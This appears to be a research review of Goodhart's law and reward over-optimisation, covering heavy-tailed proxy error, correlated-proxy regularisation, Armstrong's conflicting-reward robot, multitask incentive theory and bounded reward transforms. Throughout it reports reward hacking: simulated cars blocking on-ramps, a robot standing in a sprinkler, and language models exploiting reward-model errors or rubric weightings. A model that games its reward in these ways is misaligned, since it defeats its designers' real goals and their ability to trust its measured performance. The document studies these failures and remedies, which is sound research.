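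These results are hard to reconcile with the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, because light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent of true utility, because whatever produces a high error also makes the response worse. They acknowledge that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment may instead have had heavier tails.

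An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that dependence between error and true utility can make optimisation fail even with light tails. True utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad responses, but has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones, with utility between −1 and 1. A proxy score of 10 could come from a response with a utility of 10, which is ten standard deviations out, or from a mediocre response with an error of about 9. The second is vastly more likely because that error is only four and a half standard deviations out. However high the proxy goes, true utility stays at or below 1. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the limit works out at 1, because the better mediocre responses need slightly less error to reach a given score.

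### When more selection does harm

In the cases so far, utility returns to its starting level or stops rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection on a measure becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The paper treats the measure as the goal plus an independent gap and shows that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the gap.

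| Goal | Gap between measure and goal | Average goal as selection on the measure tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, with an excellent match at the top |

The fall in the third row occurs because, under a power law, errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Suppose they exceed it by a third on average, and candidates need a score of 10. Candidates with a goal value of 0 need an error of at least 10, so those that qualify have an average score of 13.3. Candidates with a goal value of 1 need an error of only 9, so those that qualify have an average error of 12 and an average score of 13.0. Among qualifying candidates, the worse ones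 therefore tend to score higher, and raising the threshold removes a larger share of the better ones.

A high overall correlation gives little protection against this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law error and a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is normal instead, their formula implies that a measure with the same 0.99 correlation remains informative until selection reaches about one candidate in fifty billion.

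Averaging several independent measures makes typical errors smaller, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average is as heavy-tailed as its most heavy-tailed measure. A reward that combines nine light-tailed objectives with one heavy-tailed objective can therefore still fail at the extremes.

In this account, the damage depends on the tail of the goal's distribution as well as the error's, so it also matters how people value more of a good. If the amount of a good follows a power law and its value grows with the logarithm of that amount, the value follows an exponential distribution. Diminishing returns can therefore turn a heavy-tailed goal into a light-tailed one, so that any heavy-tailed error in the proxy dominates the highest scores.

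El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. Maximising the measure then drives the goal to minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two other kinds of dependence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimisation keeps increasing the goal, whatever their correlation. Under joint normality, the average goal changes linearly with the measure, so it can't rise and then fall.

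In their other case, the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. When the threshold on the measure doubles, the average goal falls to a quarter if the tail's exponent is 3 and to a sixteenth if it is 5. A heavier tail therefore doesn't always give a worse result, because the result also depends on how the errors relate to the goal.

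### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Designers seldom know how a proxy's errors are distributed, but they often choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. A proxy must correlate positively with true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

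One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. Under normal driving the two are correlated. When the researchers optimised speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal this problem.

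Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting a policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. This measure averages the probability ratios themselves and subtracts one, whereas KL divergence averages their logarithms. If an outcome becomes a million times more likely, the ratio is a million but its logarithm is only 13.8. In the power-law example above, the change that raised the probability of errors above a million to 0.001% had a KL divergence of 0.0003. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so this limit would rule it out.

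They compare how often policies reach each situation, as well as which actions the policies choose there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If their correlation is r, the change is at least (G − √(1 − r²) √D)/r, where G is the proxy's gain and D is the divergence. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the bound is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. With the same correlation, a divergence of 4 and a gain of 1.1, it is −0.125, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

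The researchers tested this in five environments. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political downside of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to health. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplies the true reward and a smaller one supplies the proxy. The table gives the median true reward, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

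| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

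In every setting, the chi-squared limit did better than the base policy, while unlimited optimisation did worse. But in the pandemic simulation, this limit achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. These results also use the limit strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which designers wouldn't be able to observe.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same definition but trains the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its guarantee is tighter because it subtracts the square of the proxy's gain from the divergence. The part of the policy's shift that produced this gain can't also count towards the error. With the same correlation of 0.8, divergence of 1 and gain of 0.9, the minimum improvement rises from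 0.375 to 0.46.

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments and chose correlations from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their policies did better than the earlier method in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier method had visited situations the base policy never reached, partly because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training. For the chatbot, an ensemble of reward models gave only a limited improvement. Designers still have to choose a correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

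### An omitted objective is also an error

Defenders of the other accounts can reply that an objective missing from the proxy is itself an error that grows with optimisation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, the proxy's error is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, the two objectives it leaves out. Between the peak and the end of the route worked through earlier, the proxy rises by 4.14 and the error by 10, so true utility falls by 5.86, a loss that the error account and the omission account both describe.

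The omission account can also explain why responses with high error have low utility, which Kwa and colleagues say researchers still need to understand. With a shared budget, raising the proxy score leaves less for the omitted objectives, so high error and low utility go together even though no tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues mention this kind of trade-off as a reason to expect harm from extreme optimisation. Gao and colleagues likewise compare extremal Goodhart to a proxy that does not depend on relevant features.

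*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a milder example from language models. It classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the reward weight was for including something, such as a fact or a recommendation, and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or being correct. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The second group still carried some weight and its decline was small, but it was the group the rubrics rewarded least.

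Even so, the two descriptions can call for different remedies. In the gold-model experiment, the gold score defined everything that mattered and supplied every training label, so the designers hadn't left out an objective. The proxies learned the score imperfectly, and larger models and more comparisons reduced the damage. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits political cost, so measuring infections more precisely wouldn't make the policy account for it. The variant of Liu and colleagues' method that assumes a known list of features has the same weakness, because it performed worse when they evaluated it on features missing from that list.

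## Whether complementary objectives limit the damage and conflicting ones worsen it

In most of the examples so far, objectives affect one another only by sharing a budget. Real objectives often help or hinder each other more directly. A lively lesson may make pupils both more curious and better at arithmetic, while running a factory's machines harder to increase output wears them out. The last part of *When Goodharting is optimal* considers how these interactions change the outcome when an optimiser pursues the wrong reward.

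### More squares for the robot

The robot on the three squares assigns 50.1% probability to the left-square reward, so it stays on the left square forever. Armstrong then adds two squares that give some of both rewards. One gives 0.7 a turn under the left-square reward and 0.5 under the right-square reward, and the other gives the reverse. The first has an expected reward of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or 0.600 a turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square. The robot therefore chooses this compromise, even though the left square gives 1 a turn under the left-square reward. Armstrong calls this a gain from trade, the economists' term for an exchange that benefits both sides.

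In another version, the extra squares are antagonistic. One gives 1.5 under the left-square reward and −0.1 under the right-square reward, and the other gives the reverse. The first is worth 0.501 × 1.5 − 0.499 × 0.1, or 0.702, so the robot goes there and stays. If the right-square reward is the true one, this is worse for people than if the robot had never moved.

| Squares available | Payment under left and right rewards | Expected reward per turn | Right-square agent's expectation before the odds are known |
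|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 1 and 0 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| With compromise squares | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| With antagonistic squares | 1.5 and −0.1 | 0.702 | 0.7 |

The right-square agent would agree most readily in the case where losing would hurt it most (last column). An agent's willingness to agree in advance is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will fare if it loses.

The compromise squares protect the less likely reward only until the robot's belief in the left-square reward passes 62.5%. Beyond that, the left square is worth more than the compromise, and the robot again earns nothing under the right-square reward. A robot that had both kinds of extra square would also choose the antagonistic one, which is worth 0.702, over the compromise, which is worth 0.600. Complementary objectives therefore limit the damage only when a compromise exists and no available option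 is worth more.

### Weak and strong interaction

In a comment below the post, Armstrong distinguished two ways rewards can interact. In a weak interaction, raising one reward changes how easy it is to raise the other from a fixed budget. In a strong interaction, raising one reward directly raises or lowers the other. He added that diminishing returns reduce the effect of weak conflict but can't solve strong conflict. He later marked the comment as no longer endorsed because he accepted a reader's criticism of its vocabulary of "sums". The revised post keeps a similar distinction between antagonistic rewards and independent ones that compete for limited resources.

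The ten-unit budget shows how far the claim about diminishing returns holds. Suppose the first objective has very slightly more weight than the second. Under weak conflict, each unit of one objective adds 0.1 to the budget needed for a unit of the other. Under strong conflict, each unit spent on one objective also lowers the other by 0.2. The table shows the level of each objective that the robot chooses.

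| Interaction | Value of each objective = amount | Value of each objective = ln(1 + amount) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget only | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Weak conflict | 10 and 0 | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| Strong conflict, money can raise either | 10 and −2 | 4 and 4 |
| Strong conflict, nothing can raise the second | 10 and −2 | 2 and −0.4 |

With diminishing returns, weak conflict wastes some of the budget but no longer leads to neglect. The effect of strong conflict depends on whether the robot has another way to raise the objective it is damaging. If it does, it can repair the harm, and both objectives end up well above zero. Otherwise, diminishing returns make the robot stop sooner, but the damaged objective still ends below where it began because every gain in the other lowers it.

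The antagonistic squares belong to the milder kind. If the robot split its time equally between the two of them, each reward would average (1.5 − 0.1)/2, or 0.7 a turn, ignoring travel, compared with 0.6 on the two compromise squares. The robot has no reason to split its time if returns are constant, but it would if they diminish. The antagonistic squares, which looked more harmful, would then yield more of both rewards.

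Armstrong's other example is a conflict that is harder to resolve, between maximising the number of flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. If even a flourishing life contains some suffering, each new life is a gain on the first view and a loss on the second, however time or money is divided. He thinks such conflicts matter most if some possible futures are worse than extinction, because the view that loses could then end up with something worse than nothing.

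### The exchange over negative sums

Flo, who had summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, made the criticism that led to it being changed. Flo agreed with most of the post but worried that interactions between rewards would be negative-sum, with losses exceeding gains, because resources are limited. Armstrong replied that interactions can be positive-sum, with gains exceeding losses, even when resources are limited, as in most of the economy, and that the real problem was antagonistic preferences.

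Flo then suggested distinguishing between gaining access to more of a resource, which helps every objective that needs it, and spending it on one objective, which denies it to the others. Perhaps most interactions are positive-sum until some resource limit is reached, and negative-sum only afterwards. Armstrong replied that spending is generally zero-sum, not negative-sum.

Flo conceded the point and said the mistake came from picturing rivals competing for resources. If two rivals share ten units and each spends two on fighting, they have six left to divide. A single agent that serves two objectives has no one to fight, so it keeps all ten.

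The two stages remain after the correction. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which develops a training method for several rewards, describes the same pattern. Several rewards can improve together while a system is far from the Pareto frontier, but near the frontier, raising one often lowers another. If every reward rises early in training, that is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are complementary, because the system may not have reached the frontier yet.

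Flo then raised a more damaging objection, that the post at the time called the antagonistic squares negative-sum even though their rewards total 1.4 (1.5 − 0.1), more than the compromise square's 1.2 (0.7 + 0.5). Armstrong replied that the sign of a sum depends on the default outcome it is measured from, and that his default was to make no effort to raise or lower either reward. Flo pointed out that changing the default shifts both totals by the same amount, so the antagonistic square's total stays 0.2 higher.

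Flo proposed a "negative min" instead, meaning that at least one reward ends up below the default. This includes every case with a negative sum, as well as cases where one reward falls below the default while the total stays well above zero, as on the antagonistic square. Armstrong agreed that his formulation was wrong and corrected the post.

Once totals are set aside, the choice of default matters a great deal. If the default is zero for both rewards, the left square neglects the right-square reward but does not harm it. If the default is 0.5 per turn, which each reward would get from an equal split without travel, the left square also harms the right-square reward. Neth's two measures of proxy loss make the same distinction. If the right-square reward is the true one and the robot starts in the centre, staying on the left has an actual loss of 0 and an ideal loss of 1 per turn. The corresponding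 losses are 0.1 and 1.6 for the antagonistic square, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the compromise square, where a negative loss is a gain.

Flo also remarked that limited resources would often make the best outcome for one reward bad for another. Armstrong's answer about defaults doesn't fully address this. In his grids, both rewards start at zero, so a robot that neglects one can't push it below the default. But when Neth's world starts with three units each of happiness and beauty, a robot that maximises happiness reduces beauty from the default of three to zero, although only a shared budget connects the two. Scarcity alone can therefore cause the harm Flo feared, provided the neglected objective already has resources the optimiser can take.

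After the correction, Flo restated the post in terms of the shape of the Pareto frontier, saying that a robot needs a strong belief to choose an extreme on a rounded frontier, but only a moderate one on a frontier that is flat or curves inwards. Armstrong objected that normalisation, the rescaling of rewards, did not fit this account. Flo replied that a change of scale has the same effect as a change of belief. Changing the units of the left-square reward so that its numbers tripled would make the robot act as though its belief had risen from 50.1% to about 75%, past the 62.5% at which it abandons the compromise square. Armstrong liked this explanation.

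### Teachers and test scores

Economists had already analysed a similar problem for employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication.

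In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some random error, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a rate, α, for each point of measured performance. The teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. Effort on higher-order thinking pays nothing, so the teacher supplies it only as far as the work is its own reward. If both tasks get some effort, the rate that is best for employer and teacher together satisfies

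α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from one more unit of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly effort on each task becomes more costly to the teacher as it increases. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the cost of effort on the other, and is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they are complementary. The teacher's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the test's error.

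The numerator is the total effect on the employer when the teacher puts one more unit of effort into basic skills. The employer gains B₁ directly. The extra effort also changes the cost of the unmeasured task, so the teacher cuts effort there by C₁₂/C₂₂, or adds to it if C₁₂ is negative. Each unit of that change is worth B₂ to the employer. The denominator lowers the rate when scores are noisy, because the employer has to compensate a teacher who dislikes risk for pay that depends partly on luck.

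Suppose that B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1. The noisy case sets rσ² to 1.

| Tasks | C₁₂ | Best rate, exact test | Best rate, noisy test | Change in unmeasured effort if the rate rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.86 | +0.67 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Competing | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.67 |

When the tasks are complementary, the employer should pay more than basic skills alone are worth, because the reward also increases the other kind of teaching. When the tasks compete, the best rate is half of what basic skills are worth, even with a perfect test.

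Suppose that in the competing case the teacher, before doing any work, would value a small amount of either task at 1 per unit, and that the test is exact.

| Rate | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Benefit minus teacher's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Paying teachers the full value of basic skills leads them to stop teaching higher-order thinking, and does no better than a flat wage. If higher-order thinking were worth twice as much as basic skills, the formula would set the rate at zero. If it were worth three times as much, the rate would be −0.5, and the employer would do best to pay less for higher scores.

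C₁₂ corresponds to Armstrong's weak interaction because it describes how hard one task makes the other. A strong interaction would appear in B₁. For example, if drilling directly made pupils less curious, an extra hour of drilling would be worth less to the employer.

### When objectives need each other

Objectives can also be complementary because having more of one makes the other more valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that interactions in the agent's costs enter their formula directly, whereas interactions in the employer's benefits matter only through the sizes of B₁ and B₂. A school may find curiosity far more useful in pupils who can read, but this doesn't make curiosity any easier for the teacher to encourage.

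In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of home repairs, a homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The builder minds only the total effort, not how it is divided, so an hour on one task is an hour away from the other. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder completely neglects the unmeasured side. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under these conditions, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, makes speed pay better than care, so the builder puts all their effort into speed. Under a fixed price, the builder is still willing to do some work and has no reason to favour speed, so the homeowner can ask for both.

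Complementary objectives limit the damage from optimising a proxy for only one of them when raising one also raises the other or makes it easier to raise. If each only makes the other more valuable, an optimiser that accounts for this will balance them, but one that follows a proxy for a single objective will do more harm than if they were unrelated. For example, suppose ten units are divided between x and y, and the proxy counts only x. Driving y to zero loses nothing if the value is x + y, but it reduces a possible 25 to 0 if the value is x × y.

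Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why firms give employees such weak incentives. A shop manager who earned a commission on sales would neglect the value of the business, which is hard to measure and belongs to someone else. A franchisee owns that value and already has a reason to protect it, so a strong incentive to sell keeps the two aims in balance. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically received no explicit incentive pay, although the stores were otherwise very similar. This pattern fits the model but doesn't establish what caused it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer another plausible explanation for the missing bonuses in home repairs, which is that owners often change the design halfway through and a deadline clause would then lapse.

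Weak incentives help only if the agent does some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. A language model that already gives careful answers before reinforcement learning resembles the teacher in this respect, and light optimisation may leave much of that care in place. Armstrong's robot does only what it is rewarded for, so a weaker incentive would not help.

The paper's other remedy is to stop the tasks from competing. If different teachers taught basic skills and higher-order thinking at different times of day, the school could reward the basic-skills teachers for test scores without drawing effort away from higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another.

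### Which pairs conflict in practice

Most pairs of objectives in this literature compete for time or money, and diminishing returns can soften that kind of conflict. In the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues, the agent can always serve a reasonable number of decent meals. In Neth's example, a university department faces the same kind of trade-off between the number of papers and their originality. The quantity and quality of factory output also compete for workers' attention. Output and the condition of the machines are a mixed case, because a worker paid by the piece may skip maintenance to save time or may damage the machines directly by abusing them.

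It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of teaching complement each other or conflict. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the consequences of both signs of C₁₂ without settling which is correct. Opponents of test-based pay assume that the two compete for time, which is reasonable because the school day is fixed, but a pupil who reads well is also easier to teach to think.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives examples from current AI systems: a response can be more personalised but less private, more persuasive but more manipulative, or more concise but less transparent. Personalisation and privacy come closest to strong conflict, because using personal information often makes a response both more personal and less private. Persuasion needn't conflict with honesty while better arguments are available, but manipulation may become the easier way to make a response more persuasive.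 Concision conflicts with transparency only once the padding is gone, when each further cut removes something the reader could have used.

In some of these pairs, privacy, safety, legality or truthfulness is an active constraint, and the paper argues that no amount of usefulness should make up for failing to meet it. In the robot's world, this would mean forbidding any square on which either reward is negative. A robot with both kinds of extra square would then move from the antagonistic one to the compromise. Its expected reward would fall from 0.702 to 0.600, and the right-square reward would rise from −0.1 to 0.5. The constraint deals directly with Flo's "negative min", but someone has to decide in advance which objectives get a floor and where to set it.

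Compatible objectives do not prevent over-optimisation if the aggregation rule lets the policy earn one reward without the other. Correctness and brevity are compatible, since short correct solutions exist and a model can earn both rewards at once, but *Multi-Reward Hacking* reports that training on conventional combinations of the two collapsed into bare guesses.

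## Whether making rewards level off reduces over-optimisation

With a plain weighted sum, a policy can make up for a failure on one objective with an extreme score on another. Designers can discourage this by reshaping each reward so that it levels off at high scores. The proxy then has diminishing returns, whether or not people's values do. The effect depends on which quantity levels off.

### Three places where returns can diminish

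Diminishing returns can apply to the score of a single response, to the totals an agent has collected during a run, or to a policy's average results over many runs. Armstrong's robot is an example of the second kind, because a turn on a square earns less the more turns it has already spent there.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, distinguish the second kind from the third. A return is the total reward from one run. They calculate the expected utility of returns by applying the utility function to each run's totals and then averaging over runs. They calculate the utility of expected returns by averaging the totals first and then applying the utility function.

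Suppose each run has two steps and utility is the sum of the square roots of two objectives. A steady policy earns (4, 4) at every step. An alternating policy earns (9, 0) and then (0, 9). A third policy tosses a coin at the start of the run and earns either (9, 0) twice or (0, 9) twice.

| Policy | Utility of each step, added up | Expected utility of returns | Utility of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
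| Steady | 8 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Alternating | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss | 6 | 4.24 | 6 |

The coin-toss policy does worse than the steady one on the expected utility of returns but better on the utility of expected returns because, like the earlier mix of fast and safe policies, it is balanced only on average. A balanced average doesn't help the individual patient if each run is one patient's treatment, but the average may be all that matters if each run is a day's output at a factory.

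Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Vamplew and colleagues quote Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which equates goals with maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Most work on language models reshapes the score of each response, which fits this format easily. This discourages lopsided responses but doesn't measure whether a model's work is balanced over a long task. Diminishing returns over a whole run are harder to include, because the agent has to keep track of what it has already collected.

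### The log-sigmoid transform

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to turn the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer the first. A lead of 2.2 points means a 90% chance of being preferred, a lead of 4.6 means 99%, and a lead of 6.9 means 99.9%. The scores themselves don't level off as the probability approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds almost as many points as going from 90% to 99%, though a reader would barely notice the difference.

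Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so the preference data can't show which one to use. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from an explicit goal. They choose a reference response for each prompt and call a response "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. The trained model should then behave like the starting model, but restricted to good responses. The derivation has four steps:

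1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response, given that it is good, is proportional to its starting probability times the chance that it is good.
2. If training maximises a reward u minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^u.
3. The two agree if e^u equals the chance that the response is good, so u must be the logarithm of that chance.
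4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref the reference's. The reward is therefore u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

This is the log-sigmoid transform, which is nearly a straight line far below the reference and almost flat far above it. Changing the penalty weight strengthens or weakens the preference for good responses but doesn't change the formula.

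Suppose two responses have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for transformed scores. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, training on raw scores causes a large shift in behaviour in response to noise.

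The transform has no effect on best-of-n sampling with one reward, because the response with the highest score stays the same. It matters when training weighs the reward against a KL penalty, averages it over different prompts, or adds it to other rewards.

### Why adding transformed rewards acts like a logical AND

If people judge each objective independently for a given prompt and response, the chance that the response is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of that product. Maximising the sum therefore favours responses that are likely to be good on every objective.

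Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for each response, so training on their sum doesn't favour either. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed sum raises the likelihood of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8.

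The AND is soft, because a response with chances of 50% and 100% still scores slightly higher than one with 70% on both (0.50 versus 0.49). The independence assumption may also fail, for example if an irritating tone leads people to mark a response down on every objective.

Wang and colleagues balance the objectives by adjusting the reference scores rather than by weighting the transformed rewards. A lower reference makes an objective's reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the scores stay on the straight part of the curve, where the transform has no effect.

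### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

The experiments used two Anthropic datasets of human comparisons, about 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each dataset, and used prompts from the other half to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt.

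With one objective at a time, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every KL divergence tested. Comparing at equal divergence matters because a reward that levels off could otherwise look better just because it moved the policy less. One of the two judges was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller reward model's errors. But the other judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, gave the same ranking.

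The transformed rewards also reduced two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to write their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

Wang and colleagues tested both objectives together, counting a response as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on each. They compared the sum of transformed rewards with a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. The transformed sum did better under both best-of-n sampling, with up to 191 responses, and reinforcement learning. At low KL divergence there was little over-optimisation to prevent, so they attribute the advantage there to the AND effect. At high divergence the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

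They also found that combining raw rewards made over-optimisation worse. Training pushed the policy towards very high harmlessness scores, which tended to reduce helpfulness, and the policy then exploited errors in the helpfulness model to compensate. The transformed harmlessness reward levelled off, so training pushed the policy less strongly towards those very high scores.

Two further tests each removed one part of the transform. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, and applying the curve with the same reference for every prompt did worse than the raw reward. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, so a score of zero might be excellent for one question and poor for another. Levelling off therefore helped only when it began at a point suited to each prompt.

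### Rewards with an upper and a lower bound

The log-sigmoid reward can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref), which stays between 0 and 1. The table shows how much each reward rises when the raw score improves by two points.

| Raw score relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
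|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| From −2 to 0 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| From 0 to 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| From 2 to 4 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The sigmoid has diminishing returns only above the reference. Below it, returns increase, so a small improvement to a very poor response adds little reward. This matters less with one reward, because the reference is a response from the starting model and training begins near the middle of the curve. With several rewards, a sum of sigmoids wouldn't act like an AND, because a policy would gain little from improving a score that had fallen far below its reference.

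Fu and colleagues give two reasons for making the reward level off. First, their main experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to overly large changes in the policy. Second, they argue that high scores are less trustworthy than low ones, so the reward should rise quickly at first and then flatten.

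They support the first reason with a theorem. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total that the critic has to predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At their setting of 0.999, the limit is a million, so the theorem is little reassurance about these experiments. A simpler and stronger argument is that the sigmoid reward arrives once, at the end of a response, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

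In the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. The table gives its length-adjusted win rate against the same model before reinforcement learning, and its score out of ten on a conversation benchmark. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged both.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
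| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| From an average of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward badly degraded the model's responses. For example, when asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, the model wrote a string of impressive-sounding nonsense.

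The clipped reward shows that bounds alone weren't enough. Its limits followed the running average, so they probably rose with the policy's scores and never held them down. Linear rescaling doesn't level off, yet it came within four points of the sigmoid. When Fu and colleagues trained for twice as long, however, its win rate fell and the sigmoid's held up.

The sigmoid's slope is also never more than 0.25, so an extra point of raw score counts at most a quarter as much against the same KL penalty. In a separate test with the raw reward, increasing the KL penalty tenfold also improved the win rate. Part of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from weaker optimisation rather than the shape of the curve. The log-sigmoid's poor result may also partly reflect the strength of optimisation, because this experiment used the same penalty weight for every method, whereas Wang and colleagues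 compared rewards at equal divergence.

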